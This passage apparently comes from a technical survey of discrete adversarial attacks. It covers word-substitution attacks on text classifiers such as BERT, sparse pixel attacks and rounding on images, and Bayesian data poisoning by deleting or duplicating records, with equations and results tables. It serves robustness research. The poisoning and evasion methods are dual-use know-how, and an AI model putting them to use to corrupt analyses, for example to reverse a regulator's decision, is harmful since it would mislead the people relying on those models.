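Attacks that search directly over real text remain competitive. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026) used a genetic algorithm to lower a word-based classifier's accuracy from 76.8% to 5.8%, while BAE, which takes its replacement words from a language model, lowered it to 27.6%. But the genetic algorithm changed 21% of the words and BAE only 13%, so the result doesn't show which would be stronger with an equal budget.

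### Checking that the meaning survives

An edited text can be real, grammatical and within budget and still be an invalid attack if the edits change its meaning. If they turn a favourable review into an unfavourable one, a classifier is right to change its prediction. For malware, the add-only rule was meant to preserve a program's function, but no such simple rule preserves the meaning of a sentence. Guo and colleagues note that inserting the word "not" can reverse it.

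Researchers therefore use several automatic measures. Perplexity is high when a language model assigns a text low probability, so a large rise suggests unnatural wording. A grammar checker counts new errors. To compare meaning, researchers use a sentence encoder to turn each text into one vector, then compare the vectors' directions. BERTScore instead matches the tokens of the two texts by comparing context-dependent vectors. Both methods give values close to 1 for similar texts. The table shows Gaiński and Bałazy's averages for AG News.

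| Measure | BERT-Attack | GBDA | MANGO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under attack (%) | 20.1 | 12.9 | 2.7 |
| Rise in perplexity (%) | 86 | 241 | 30 |
| Added grammar errors per text | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| Sentence similarity | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| BERTScore | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.83 |

MANGO did better than GBDA on every measure. BERT-Attack kept the meaning closest to the original, partly because it stops as soon as the classifier is wrong, while GBDA and MANGO continue until the classifier is wrong by a margin. They also optimise a version of BERTScore directly, so BERTScore is a poor independent check on them.

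An edited text can score high on similarity to the original even when its correct label has changed. In one of GBDA's successful attacks, the classifier had to decide whether a statement about pesticide limits contradicted another text. The attack changed "no assigned value" to "varying assigned value", and the classifier stopped predicting a contradiction. A careful reader might well agree, because the edit removed "no". MANGO changed a news item about bankruptcy reform in Brazil into one about "golf reform" and election laws, which a reader might no longer classify as business either.

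Human checks suggest such cases are common. Hou and colleagues asked four people to label 100 SST-2 reviews that both TextGrad and a version of BAE had successfully attacked. On average, only 43.5% of TextGrad's texts and 39.75% of BAE's kept their original label. Random guessing between positive and negative would give 50%, so many of the edits probably reversed the sentiment. If the same share held for all of TextGrad's successes on this dataset, its success rate would fall from 93.5% to about 41%. Yang and colleagues found a much smaller effect on IMDB, where human accuracy dropped by 10.5% for Greedy Attack and 7.5% for Gumbel Attack. Those reviews average over 300 words, so changing a few leaves most of the evidence for the label in place.

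The problem persists in newer attacks. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) manually checked word-level edits to fact-checking texts and found that 7% preserved the meaning, 63% changed it and 30% were nonsense. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) found that replacements chosen by gradients alone tended to be nonsensical, while those suggested by a language model were much more readable and still fooled the target models. However, BeamAttack also took its replacements from a language model, and a word that fits the sentence can still change its meaning, as an antonym does.

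Language models can now do some of the checking. *LBA* (2026) used GPT-4o to judge attacks on BERT, and three earlier methods received fluency scores of only 10% to 14% on AG News. *SPARTA* (Zinkovich, Antonov and colleagues, 2025) tested such judges against human decisions on 310 pairs of original and altered prompts. The models often accepted paraphrases so abstract that they read like riddles. The best combination of a judge and extra filters found 85% of the valid paraphrases, but people had rejected about a third of those it accepted.

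## Images: choosing k pixels and whole-number colours

An ordinary image file stores each pixel as three whole numbers from 0 to 255, one each for red, green and blue. As with text, an attack that may change at most k pixels involves two discretisations. The attacker chooses which pixels to change, then which whole number to give each colour channel. A pixel has 256³ (about 16.8 million) possible colours, but each channel's values lie on a scale, so neighbouring colours usually have similar effects.

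Choosing the pixels and rounding their colours are rarely both difficult in the same attack. Attacks that change only a few pixels tend to change them a lot, so rounding matters little and the difficulty is in choosing which pixels to change. If an attack changes every pixel slightly, there are no pixels to choose, but rounding can erase the changes.

### Counting pixels

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, count a pixel once if any of its channels changes. JSMA, an earlier greedy attack, counts each channel separately, so recolouring one pixel can use three units of its budget. *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks* (2025) covers both ways of counting and adds a third, which counts groups. Below, each changed pixel counts once, as in Carlini and Wagner.

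Carlini and Wagner look for a small set of pixels by elimination. Their attack first lets every pixel change and finds a misclassified image close to the original. It then multiplies each pixel's change by the slope of the loss with respect to that pixel, resets the pixel with the smallest product to its original colour for good, and optimises the others again. It repeats this until it can no longer fool the classifier. Ranking pixels by the size of the change alone left 1.5 times as many changed pixels, since a large change may have little effect on the classifier.

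On CIFAR-10, whose photographs are 32 × 32 pixels, the attack needed to change 13 pixels on average to produce a randomly chosen wrong class, compared with 58 for the better of two versions of JSMA. Like MiBTack, the attack searches for the smallest budget that works, and it runs a new optimisation after each removal.

### A soft mask that sums to k

An attacker with a fixed k can instead learn a score rᵢ for each pixel and change the k pixels with the highest scores. But top-k selection, like rounding at a threshold, gives the scores no useful gradient. Antczak, Książek and colleagues (2026), in *Fast LapSum*, get a gradient from a soft version of top-k called LapSum:

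pᵢ = σ((rᵢ − b)/t), with b chosen so that p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ = k.

Here t is a temperature, and σ is the cumulative distribution function of the Laplace distribution, an S-shaped curve:

σ(u) = ½eᵘ if u ≤ 0, and 1 − ½e⁻ᵘ if u > 0.

A pixel whose score equals the threshold b gets a mask entry of ½. Raising b lowers every entry, so the entries sum to k for exactly one value of b.

For the scores 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3, with k = 2 and t = 0.1, the threshold is about 0.554. The mask values are then 0.984, 0.685, 0.292 and 0.039, which add up to 2.

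Although the mask's entries sum to 2, all four are above zero, so applying it directly would partly change all four pixels. The budget projection used for graphs can clip some entries to exactly zero, but LapSum never does. Its mask approaches k ones and n − k zeros only as the temperature approaches zero.

The name Fast LapSum refers to a quicker way of finding b. Between two neighbouring scores, the sum of the mask has the form

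constant − A·e^(b/t) + B·e^(−b/t),

so once the scores are in order, a quadratic equation gives b exactly. For very large images, the method first uses a random sample to narrow down where b must lie, then sorts only the scores in that range. With a million scores this took 0.92 milliseconds, compared with 41 for the earlier LapSum code, which used bisection.

### Hard selection forwards, soft gradient backwards

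The attack's forward pass uses ordinary top-k selection, so the classifier always receives an image with at most k changed pixels. The backward pass uses the gradient of the soft mask. This is a straight-through gradient, as in BinarizedAttack, but it uses the slope of a smooth curve instead of the constant 1.

Let gᵢ be the slope of the attack loss with respect to mask entry i. Raising one score also raises b, which lowers all the other entries. When we include this effect, the slope with respect to the score rᵢ is

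fᵢ(gᵢ − ḡ), where fᵢ = e^(−|rᵢ − b|/t)/(2t)

and ḡ is the average of all the slopes, weighted by the fᵢ. A score therefore rises only if its pixel looks more useful than this average. In PGD, the multiplier μ imposes a similar comparison. The factor fᵢ is largest for pixels near the threshold, where a small change in score could alter the selection.

The attack also learns a replacement colour for each pixel. It starts with nearly equal scores and colours close to the originals, and lowers the temperature from 1 to 0.05 as it runs. An image counts as a success only if it still fools the classifier after conversion to 8-bit colour.

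Under these equations, a pixel outside the current top k doesn't affect the image, so its replacement colour gets no gradient and stays within a few levels of the original. Its mask slope then measures the benefit of an almost unchanged colour, which is a poor guide to what a better colour could do. *SegPAR* (2026) describes how Sparse-PGD, an earlier attack that also learns a mask and a set of colours, can avoid this problem by updating the colours with a gradient that ignores the mask, as well as with one restricted to the selected pixels.

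### When the sum drifts

DFTopK, another soft version of top-k, sets the threshold halfway between the k-th highest score and the next one, so it doesn't need to solve for b. In the four-score example, the threshold is 0.55, and with the Laplace curve the mask would add up to 2.03. As the temperature approaches zero, the LapSum threshold converges to the same midpoint.

At higher temperatures, many scores below the threshold still get sizeable entries, and the two methods can give very different totals. For example, an attack on a 224 × 224 image might start with almost equal scores, k = 100 and t = 1. A midpoint threshold would then give each of the 50,176 pixels an entry of about ½, for a total of about 25,000. LapSum raises b to about 5.5, so each entry is about 0.002 and the total is 100. In a benchmark by Antczak and colleagues with k equal to a sixteenth of the number of scores, DFTopK's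 mask added up to about 3.46 times k.

This drift would alter only the gradient. The attack's output would still be valid, because top-k selection in the forward pass enforces the budget with either mask. Antczak and colleagues didn't run their attack with DFTopK, so we don't know whether an exact sum would make it stronger. DFTopK was the faster of the two with 10,000 scores, taking 0.48 milliseconds compared with 1.59, but it was slower with a million.

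### Results on ordinary and very large images

Antczak and colleagues attacked 1,000 labelled photographs from ImageNet that the classifiers ConvNeXt-V2 Tiny and ResNet-50 both classified correctly. They compared their attack with Sparse-PGD and PGD-L0, the attack from *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks* that keeps the nearest permitted image with k changed pixels. Each attack had up to 500 steps and three restarts. The table gives the percentage of images on which each attack succeeded.

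| Classifier and budget | Fast LapSum | Sparse-PGD | PGD-L0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt, 10 pixels | 11.9 | 7.2 | 2.3 |
| ConvNeXt, 100 pixels | 78.6 | 47.0 | 20.3 |
| ConvNeXt, 500 pixels | 100.0 | 94.6 | 82.5 |
| ResNet-50, 10 pixels | 24.5 | 15.5 | 4.8 |
| ResNet-50, 100 pixels | 92.6 | 66.3 | 48.2 |
| ResNet-50, 500 pixels | 100.0 | 98.2 | 91.8 |

With a budget of 100 pixels, about 0.2% of a 224 × 224 image, a tester using only Sparse-PGD would report that ConvNeXt resists 53% of attacks, when the true figure is at most 21.4%. This difference is too large to be chance with 1,000 images. Part of it may come from tuning, since Antczak and colleagues chose their attack's learning rate separately for each classifier, using 100 other images.

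On ConvNeXt, a run took an average of 3.3 seconds with Fast LapSum, 6.2 with Sparse-PGD and 10.5 with PGD-L0. On ResNet-50, the times were 1.3, 3.1 and 5.8 seconds. Runs stop as soon as they succeed, so a stronger attack also finishes sooner.

A second experiment used ten photographs of 2.35 to 2.99 million pixels from the DIV2K dataset. These have no class labels, so the goal was to change ConvNeXt's original prediction. The attack never succeeded with a budget of 100 or 500 pixels. It succeeded on four of the ten photographs with a budget of 1,000 pixels, six with 1,500 and eight with 2,000.

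The DIV2K experiment compared Fast LapSum only with the older LapSum code, which computes the same mask. Both succeeded on the same images. Fast LapSum calculated the mask 6 to 17 times faster, but the whole attack ran only about twice as fast because running the classifier takes most of the remaining time.

### Checking each swap by its true loss

Antczak and colleagues' attack follows the gradient at every step, whether or not the loss improves. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) argues that this is risky when a single edit can take a colour from one end of its scale to the other. If colours are scaled from 0 to 1 and the slope at a pixel changes by at most λ per unit of colour, the predicted effect of recolouring the pixel can be wrong by up to 3λ/2.

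The measurements support this concern. The correlation between the predicted and true effects of adding a pixel was only 0.10 to 0.28 on nine defended CIFAR-10 classifiers, and −0.21 to 0.04 on five ImageNet models. On two adversarially trained ImageNet models, the gradient predicted that recolouring one of its top 0.1% of pixels would lower the margin by 0.07 to 0.08 on average, but doing so raised the margin by 0.02 to 0.05.

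The paper's own attack, GRS, uses the gradient only to suggest changes. It keeps a set of k pixels and repeatedly proposes swapping some of them for others, as follows:

1. It draws pixels to add at random, favouring those with high gradient scores only loosely.
2. It draws pixels to remove from a ranking that it follows more closely, because the gradient turned out to be a better guide to which pixels are useless.
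3. It sets each channel of a new pixel to 0 or 255, depending on the sign of the slope.
4. It computes the true loss and keeps the swap only if the loss has improved.

Step 3 uses only the ends of the colour scale, which are whole numbers, so the colours need no rounding. Step 4 has by far the largest effect. When the attack accepted every swap, its failure rate rose by 9 to 29 percentage points.

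A simple model in the paper suggests why. Suppose an image has 1,024 pixels, 50 of which are helpful, and an attack that chooses k = 20 pixels needs ten of the helpful ones to succeed. If the gradient is useless and the attack accepts every step, at most one set of pixels in about 70 million succeeds. An attack that swaps random pixels and keeps only improvements needs about 300 steps.

The usual standard for such tests, sparse-AutoAttack, runs two versions of Sparse-PGD and a gradient-free random search called Sparse-RS, and counts an image as broken if any of them succeeds. On two models trained to resist few-pixel attacks, Sparse-PGD left 75% to 84% of the images unbroken, while Sparse-RS left 35% to 61%. On one ImageNet model with k = 50, Sparse-PGD was stronger, leaving 30.5% unbroken compared with 40.3% for Sparse-RS. GRS came within a percentage point of sparse-AutoAttack or beat it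 in 17 of 18 settings, using less than half of sparse-AutoAttack's maximum computation.

No published test compares GRS with Fast LapSum. Antczak and colleagues didn't compare their attack with Sparse-RS or test it on models trained against few-pixel attacks, where gradient-led attacks did worst. Their attack may therefore be less dominant on defended models.

The choice of pixels also causes problems in training. In *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing*, Zhong, Huang and Liu (2025) trained models on attacks that take a single gradient step. These attacks changed poorly chosen pixels, and the models could learn to resist them while remaining vulnerable to stronger attacks.

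### Why rounding erases small changes

When an attack may change every pixel, it only has to convert real-valued colours to whole numbers. Carlini and Wagner optimise the colours between 0 and 1, multiply by 255 and round to the nearest integer. They note that earlier work could mostly ignore this step because its changes were larger. A change of 10% of the scale is about 25 levels, and rounding shifts it by at most half a level. Their own attacks make much smaller changes, and one could give an ImageNet photograph any chosen label by altering only the lowest bit of each colour value, the smallest change an 8-bit image allows.

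An image with 10,000 colour values shows what can go wrong. Suppose the margin for the true class is 5, and the classifier fails when the margin drops below 0. Raising any one of 1,000 strong values by one level lowers the margin by 0.003, and raising any one of the other 9,000 weak values by one level lowers it by 0.001. An attack that minimises Euclidean distance changes each value in proportion to its effect on the margin, so it raises the strong values by 0.9 levels and the weak values by 0.3.

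| Version | Strong values | Weak values | Margin | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before rounding | +0.9 | +0.3 | −0.4 | 1,620 |
| Rounded to the nearest level | +1 | 0 | 2.0 | 1,000 |
| Rounded, then repaired | +1, or +2 for 667 of them | 0 | −0.001 | 3,001 |
| Rounded in the direction of the gradient | +1 | +1 | −7.0 | 10,000 |
| Changes eight times as large, then rounded | +7 | +2 | −34 | 85,000 |

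Rounding removes the half of the attack's effect that came from the weak values. When the changes are eight times as large, rounding removes only about a tenth of the effect.

Bonnet, Furon and Bas make the same point in *What if Adversarial Samples were Digital Images?* (2020), using the fast gradient sign method with step size ε. If ε is below half a level, rounding cancels the attack. If ε is between half a level and one level, rounding enlarges every change to a full level.

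Rounding can also undo attacks that stop just past the decision boundary, as in the malware tests. *Walking on the Edge* (2019) reports this for low-distortion attacks on images.

### How many attacks survived

Bu, Duan and colleagues (2019), in *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem*, examined 35 published methods for finding adversarial images. Of these, 34 worked with real-valued colours, and 29 did nothing about rounding. They also ran 20 publicly available tools with default settings. Rounding lowered the success rate of 14 tools, and eight of them lost more than half their successes. The table gives results for nine of the tools, each run on 100 ImageNet images.

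| Attack | Success before rounding (%) | After rounding (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BIM | 100 | 100 |
| JSMA | 96 | 96 |
| GenAttack | 100 | 91 |
| L-BFGS | 100 | 77 |
| NES-PGD | 100 | 53 |
| Boundary attack | 100 | 28 |
| DeepFool | 100 | 23 |
| Bandits | 94 | 11 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 100 | 10 |

The tools attacked different classifiers, so the table doesn't rank them against each other. The two that lost nothing, BIM and JSMA, use only whole-number values. BIM moves in whole levels, and JSMA sets each value it changes to 0 or 255. For the Carlini–Wagner attack, the mean squared change was 1.51 × 10⁻⁶, which on a scale from 0 to 1 means a typical change of about 0.3 of a level.

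A default setting in Foolbox, a library of attacks, can cause the same failure. It adds a search that shrinks each successful perturbation towards the original image. With that search on, the share of BIM's successes lost to rounding rose from 0% to 90%.

### Remedies and repair

Bu and colleagues first tried to fix the tools by changing their settings. The fast gradient sign method had a step of 0.3, or 76.5 levels, and changing it to exactly 76 levels removed its small loss. Other attacks could only trade one cost for another:

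- **Whole-level steps.** NES-PGD's success after rounding rose from 53% to 73%, but it needed about 215,000 queries per image instead of 12,500.
- **Larger changes.** Stopping the boundary attack early raised its success from 28% to 51%, with a mean squared change about 19 times as large. Larger changes hardly helped DeepFool.
- **A wider margin.** Making the Carlini–Wagner attack continue further past the boundary raised its success from 10% to 99%, with about four times the mean squared change. ZOO, which estimates the gradient from queries, then found no adversarial images at all.

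Repairing the rounded image causes less distortion. When rounding breaks an attack, Carlini and Wagner run a greedy search over neighbouring whole-number images, changing one colour value at a time. In the example above, the search would raise 667 of the strong values by one more level. They report that the search never failed for their attacks.

Bu and colleagues tested this search on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. It raised the success rate of the rounded images from 22.89% to 99.67% and increased the mean squared change by less than 1%. The changes were typically around 17 levels, so the original attacks probably failed because they stopped too close to the boundary, not because the changes were too small to survive rounding. The search can be long and needs the classifier's gradient many times, so it is hard to use when the attacker can only query the model.

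Bonnet and colleagues replace the one-at-a-time search with a choice to round each value down or up. Their follow-up, *Adversarial Images through Stega Glasses* (2020), describes how to make these choices jointly. It approximates the loss as linear, so the effects of the rounding choices add up, and uses a weight λ to balance the predicted effect on the classifier against the visible or detectable change. For a given λ, the attacker can choose each value separately, as with the multiplier μ in the budget projection. The attacker then uses bisection to find the smallest λ that works, running the real classifier on each rounded image because the linear approximation is crude.

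*DMS* (2024) uses a simpler rule that rounds each value up or down according to its gradient. In the example this succeeds easily, but the squared distance is more than three times that of the repaired image. Random rounding would also work in the example. If the attacker rounds each value up with a probability equal to its fractional part, the margin falls by 5.4 on average, the same drop as without rounding, and varies by only about 0.05 between draws.

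Some threat models let the attacker skip rounding. The rules of a 2017 competition, for example, allowed attackers to feed real numbers straight into the classifier. Bonnet and colleagues object that someone attacking a photo-sharing site has to upload an image file, and that a defender could block most published attacks by checking for whole numbers. By their count, 22 of 25 papers on such attacks at major 2019 computer-vision conferences produced outputs that weren't valid images.

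The same distinction affects verification tools, which try to prove that no adversarial image exists within a given distance. A proof that covers all real-valued colours also covers whole-number colours, but a real-valued counterexample may stop working when its colours are rounded. When Bu and colleagues tested MIPVerify, one such tool, it found counterexamples for 42 of 100 MNIST images, but none of them still fooled the classifier after rounding.

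## Training data: deleting and duplicating whole records

An attacker who can reach a data set before someone analyses it may be able to succeed by deleting some records and duplicating others, without altering any. Carreau, Naveiro and Caballero (2025), in *Poisoning Bayesian Inference via Data Deletion and Replication*, develop such attacks on Bayesian statistics. The attacker chooses a whole number of copies for each record, which allows more options than the yes-or-no choice of flipping an edge.

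A Bayesian analysis starts from a prior distribution, which assigns a probability to each possible value of an unknown quantity θ before the data arrive. The posterior distribution gives the updated probabilities, and is proportional to the prior times the probability of every record given θ. If the attacker gives record i a weight wᵢ, its probability enters the posterior wᵢ times:

posterior(θ) ∝ prior(θ) × p(x₁ | θ)^w₁ × … × p(xₙ | θ)^wₙ.

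A weight of 0 deletes a record, 1 leaves it unchanged and 2 duplicates it. The total change, |w₁ − 1| + … + |wₙ − 1|, may not exceed the budget B. Each deletion or extra copy uses one unit of that budget. No weight may exceed a limit L, and if L = 1, the attacker can only delete records.

The attacker also specifies a target posterior, for example one in which a regression slope is centred on zero and everything else is unchanged. The attack minimises the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the target and the posterior the analyst will get. This divergence is zero only if the two distributions match.

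### Gradient steps on fractional copies

The formula also accepts a weight of 0.3 or 1.6, so the attacker can relax the weights to real numbers. Carreau and colleagues prove that the KL divergence is convex in the weights, so gradient descent can't get stuck in a poor local minimum. Their main method, SGD-R2 (stochastic gradient descent with rounded relaxation), repeats three steps:

1. It draws samples of θ from the current weighted posterior and from the target.
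2. For each record, it averages log p(xᵢ | θ) over both sets of samples. The current posterior's average minus the target's estimates the slope for that weight.
3. It moves every weight against its slope and projects the result back onto the allowed region.

A record with a positive slope fits the current posterior better than it fits the target, so the attack lowers its weight. For most models, the samples come from Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) simulation, which takes up most of the running time.

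The allowed region is the overlap of a box, in which every weight lies between 0 and L, and an l1 ball, in which the total change is at most B. *Mind the Box* (Croce and Hein, 2021) derives the nearest-point projection onto this region for image attacks. For record weights, it extends the budget projection for edge flips to changes in two directions. The projection moves every weight towards 1 by the same amount λ, stopping at 1, and then clips it to the box. The budget determines λ the same way it determined μ.

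Projecting onto the ball first and the box afterwards wastes budget compared with the exact projection onto both at once. Suppose a gradient step leaves three weights at 4, 1.8 and 0.4, with B = 2 and L = 2. The exact projection uses λ = 0.2 and gives 2, 1.6 and 0.6, a total change of 2. Projecting onto the ball alone requires λ = 1 and gives 3, 1 and 1. Clipping then reduces the 3 to 2, so the total change is only 1. Croce and Hein found this shortcut in two earlier image attacks, and the exact projection strengthened the attacks in almost every case they tested.

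### Rounding to the nearest allowed copies

After the last round, SGD-R2 has real-valued weights v₁, …, vₙ within the budget. Let Dᵢ = |vᵢ − 1| be the change to record i. The rounding has a closed form:

1. Keep the whole part of every Dᵢ.
2. Subtract the sum of these whole parts from B to find how much budget remains.
3. Among the fractional parts above one half, round up the largest ones, as far as the remaining budget allows. Round all the others down.
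4. Apply each rounded change in its original direction, up or down from 1.

The table works through five records with B = 4 and L = 3.

| Record | Relaxed weight | Dᵢ | Whole part | Fractional part | Final weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 2 | 2.7 | 1.7 | 1 | 0.7 | 3 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.55 | 0.55 | 0 | 0.55 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0 | 0.35 | 1 |

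The whole parts use one of the budget's four units, which leaves three. Four fractional parts exceed one half, so the rule rounds up the first three and leaves record 4 unchanged. Ordinary rounding would also have duplicated record 4, for a total change of 5, which exceeds the budget.

No allowed set of whole weights is closer. If εᵢ is the fractional part of a record's weight and αᵢ is the number of units added to its whole part, the squared distance is the sum of (εᵢ − αᵢ)². Adding two or more units to a record is never best, because adding one would be closer and use less budget. Going below the whole part doesn't help either, even if it frees a unit for another record, because moving that unit back always reduces the squared distance. The change is 2(ε′ − ε − 1), where ε′ belongs to the record that gives up the unit and ε to the one that regains it, and this is negative because ε′ is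 below 1.

Every αᵢ is therefore 0 or 1, and the "at most k" rule for binary edits gives the best choice, using the fractional parts as scores and the remaining budget as k. In the example, the squared distance is 0.715, and rounding up record 4 instead of record 3 would raise it to 0.815. The result also stays inside the box, because a number between 0 and L stays in that range when rounded to a neighbouring whole number.

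### Comparison with one-shot and greedy attacks

Carreau and colleagues compare the relaxed method with two that use whole copies throughout. Their version of FGSM computes the slopes once, on the original data, and deletes or duplicates the B records with the steepest slopes. Integer-steps coordinate descent (ISCD) greedily changes one weight by one unit, re-estimates the slopes and repeats. ISCD and the relaxed method have second-order versions, 2O-ISCD and 2O-R2, which also use the estimated curvature.

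On 100 simulated observations with L = 2, the attacker tried to move a regression slope from about 0.3 to zero, with budgets from 5 to 55. FGSM was clearly the worst method. Beyond a budget of 30, its KL divergence rose again because it kept making changes after the slope had passed zero. The other methods reached a divergence of around 0.1, and the second-order versions did best at budgets of 30 to 40.

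The second test used 404 houses in Boston, and the attacker tried to remove the estimated effect of the number of rooms on price. With a budget of 30 (about 7% of the records), 2O-ISCD lowered the average estimate from 3.2 to 0.8 and the KL divergence from 96 to 22. FGSM approached the target more slowly and overshot it at budgets above 40. The table gives the time in seconds for one attack.

| Attack | Simulated data, B = 30 | Housing, B = 30 | Housing, B = 60 |
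|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.004 | 5.5 | 5.2 |
| 2O-ISCD | 0.077 | 82.2 | 155.8 |
| 2O-R2 | 1.9 | 18.4 | 26.8 |

The greedy attack is faster on the simulated data, where sampling takes almost no time. On the housing data, every gradient needs a new MCMC run, and the greedy attack needs about one gradient for each unit of the budget B. The relaxed attack changes all the weights at once and converges in a few rounds, so its running time depends much less on B.

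An attack can succeed without a low KL divergence. In a third test, on 979 text messages, the attacker wanted a spam filter to treat the word "your" as a sign of a legitimate message. FGSM had the worst divergence, yet with 25 changes it made the analyst more than 90% sure of the false conclusion. Neither 2O-ISCD nor 2O-R2 made the analyst that sure, probably because they also optimized for keeping the estimates for the other words unchanged.

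In a trial of small loans to 16,560 Mexican businesses, the same objective kept an attack from deleting an extreme outlier. Carreau and colleagues had allowed a single deletion and set a moderate target. Deleting the outlier would have raised the estimated benefit of the loans considerably, but it would also have moved the estimated noise level away from its target. With a more extreme target and 20 changes, 2O-ISCD moved the average estimate from −4.71 to 6.28 and made the benefit look reliable.

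### Why a larger budget can make the attack worse

In the simulated regression, the relaxed attacks got worse when the budget rose above 40, while 2O-ISCD did not. Carreau and colleagues measured the objective before and after rounding and traced the decline to the rounding step. As the budget grew, fewer weights were whole numbers before rounding, and rounding worsened the objective more. The projection may explain this, because λ is large when the budget is small and pushes many weights to exactly 1. When the budget is large, λ is zero and the weights can settle at any fraction.

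The rounding already finds the nearest allowed point exactly, so a better algorithm for the same problem couldn't recover this loss. But the nearest point may be a weak attack. Suppose deleting any one of ten similar records lowers an estimate by 0.01, and the effects add up. Gradient descent gives all ten the same weight because their slopes are equal.

| Reduction wanted | Budget | Relaxed weight of each record | Records deleted after rounding | Reduction achieved |
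|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.06 | 6 | 0.4 | 6 | 0.06 |
| 0.06 | 10 | 0.4 | 10 | 0.10 |

The relaxed attack hits its target in all three rows. In the first, deleting any four records would also have hit the target exactly, but rounding returns the original data set because it is closer to the relaxed weights, with a squared distance of 1.6 compared with 2.4 for four deletions. In the last row, the extra budget lets rounding delete four records too many.

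As with projective ranking, a tester can try all the smaller budgets and keep the best result. That would have removed the decline above 40, but it wouldn't help in the first row of the table.

### Aiming at one estimate or one decision

*Steering Bayesian Inference and Decisions through Data Poisoning* (Naveiro, Caballero and Maroñas, 2026) keeps the weights, the projection and the rounding rule but changes the objective to the maximum mean discrepancy. In its simplest form, this is the sum of squared errors in a few averages that the attacker chooses. The attacker can then target one coefficient and leave the rest of the posterior unspecified.

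The new objective isn't convex in general, so the guarantee for the relaxed search is weaker. Naveiro and colleagues prove that SGD-R2 approaches a point where no small allowed change would improve the objective, up to an error that depends on the sampling noise. The error disappears only if the number of samples grows from one iteration to the next. The proof also assumes independent samples, but the attack uses MCMC on most models. And it covers the weights from a randomly chosen iteration, while the attack rounds the weights from the last one.

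They also bound the cost of rounding. If F is the attacker's objective, which the attack minimises, v the relaxed weights and ŵ the rounded ones, then

F(ŵ) − F(v) ≤ ∇F(v) · (ŵ − v) + (ξ/2)‖ŵ − v‖²,

where ξ is the largest curvature of F in any direction. The rounding rule minimises ‖ŵ − v‖² and ignores the gradient term. It also treats all directions alike, although F may be steep in one and flat in another. In the first row of the ten-record example, the gradient at v is zero and ξ is 0.002. The bound for leaving the data unchanged is 0.0016, which is also the true cost. For deleting four records the bound is higher, at 0.0024, but the true cost is zero.

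The experiments show the same overshoot. The goal was to move one coefficient from 2 to 0 in a dataset of 200 simulated observations with two correlated predictors. With a budget of 100, SGD-R2, ISCD and Adam-R2 (a variant of SGD-R2 with a different step rule) all brought it very close to 0. When the predictors had a correlation of 0.95, Adam-R2 pushed the coefficient past 0 at large budgets. The relaxed weights put the coefficient on target, so Naveiro and colleagues attribute the overshoot to the rounding.

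One test used 152 soil samples from the banks of the Meuse. The attacker wanted to hide a link between flooding and zinc pollution and could only delete records. With 20 deletions, both relaxed attacks came close to the target. In one of the best runs, Adam-R2 lowered the average estimate from 0.42 to 0.05. ISCD needed 30 deletions to reach the target, and FGSM didn't reach it with 40.

FGSM's weakness here is that it ranks the records only once. When it can only delete records and targets a single average, its ranking is essentially the same as that of a standard check for whether a few records drive a result. Huang, Burt and colleagues (2024), in *Approximations to worst-case data dropping*, compared that check with several alternatives on ordinary linear regression, asking whether deleting under 1% of the data could reverse the sign of an estimate. One alternative gave the records fractional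 weights, and they then dropped those with the lowest weights. Only a simple greedy method passed every test. One outlier can hide the influence of another, and a greedy method finds the second after removing the first.

The relaxed attacks beat the greedy one, ISCD, on the Meuse data, so the evidence doesn't favour one approach everywhere. The greedy method that Huang and colleagues recommend computes the exact effect of each deletion, which is fast in linear regression. ISCD had to rely on noisy slopes estimated from MCMC samples, and its mistakes may have built up.

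The attack in the last experiment aims to reverse a decision. A regulator uses radon measurements from 919 Minnesota homes to decide whether a new home in Lake County needs treatment. Treatment costs 2,000, and the expected health cost without it is about 2,188, so the regulator should order it. SGD-R2 deleted the records of seven homes, all in other counties, which lowered the expected health cost to 1,976 and reversed the decision. With six deletions, the two costs were equal to within a simulation error of about 2, so a slightly better choice of six homes might also reverse the decision.

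## When discretisation weakens an attack and when it cannot

In the ten-record example, rounding eliminated the attack's effect at one budget and did not weaken it at another. Most such differences depend on how the effects of separate edits on the attack loss combine, and on whether the loss on a fractional input equals the average loss over the discrete inputs an attacker could draw from it.

In this section, L(S) is the rise in attack loss after making the set of edits S, so L is zero when S is empty.

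### Edits whose effects add up

Suppose each edit i adds a fixed gain wᵢ to the loss, whatever other edits the attacker makes. Top-k selection is then optimal, provided it leaves out edits with negative gains. If a set contains edit i but omits edit j, and wⱼ > wᵢ, swapping them raises the loss by wⱼ − wᵢ. Dropping an edit with a negative gain also raises the loss, so no other set is optimal unless there are ties.

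Each wᵢ must be the true gain from making the whole edit. The slope at the start of an edit can have the wrong sign, as in the earlier 0.4t − 0.6t² example, so choosing the k edits with the largest slopes can give a poor result even when the edits' effects are additive.

Lei, Wu and colleagues show in *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification* (2018) that replacing the classifier's output with its linear approximation at the original text always leads to this additive case, in which the predicted effect of changing several words is a sum with one term per word. Top-k then solves the approximate problem exactly, so any weakness comes from the approximation. They also prove that the original problem is NP-hard, even for some convex classifiers, so there is probably no efficient method that always finds the best edits.

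### Redundant edits

Suppose link 1 makes a model misclassify five nodes, link 2 affects four of the same five, and link 3 affects three others.

| Links added | Nodes misclassified |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 |
| 1 and 2 | 5 |
| 1 and 3 | 8 |
| 2 and 3 | 7 |
| All three | 8 |

With a budget of two, top-k picks links 1 and 2, for a total of 5. Greedy selection adds link 1 and rescores the others. Link 2 now adds nothing and link 3 adds 3, so it picks link 3, for a total of 8, the best possible result.

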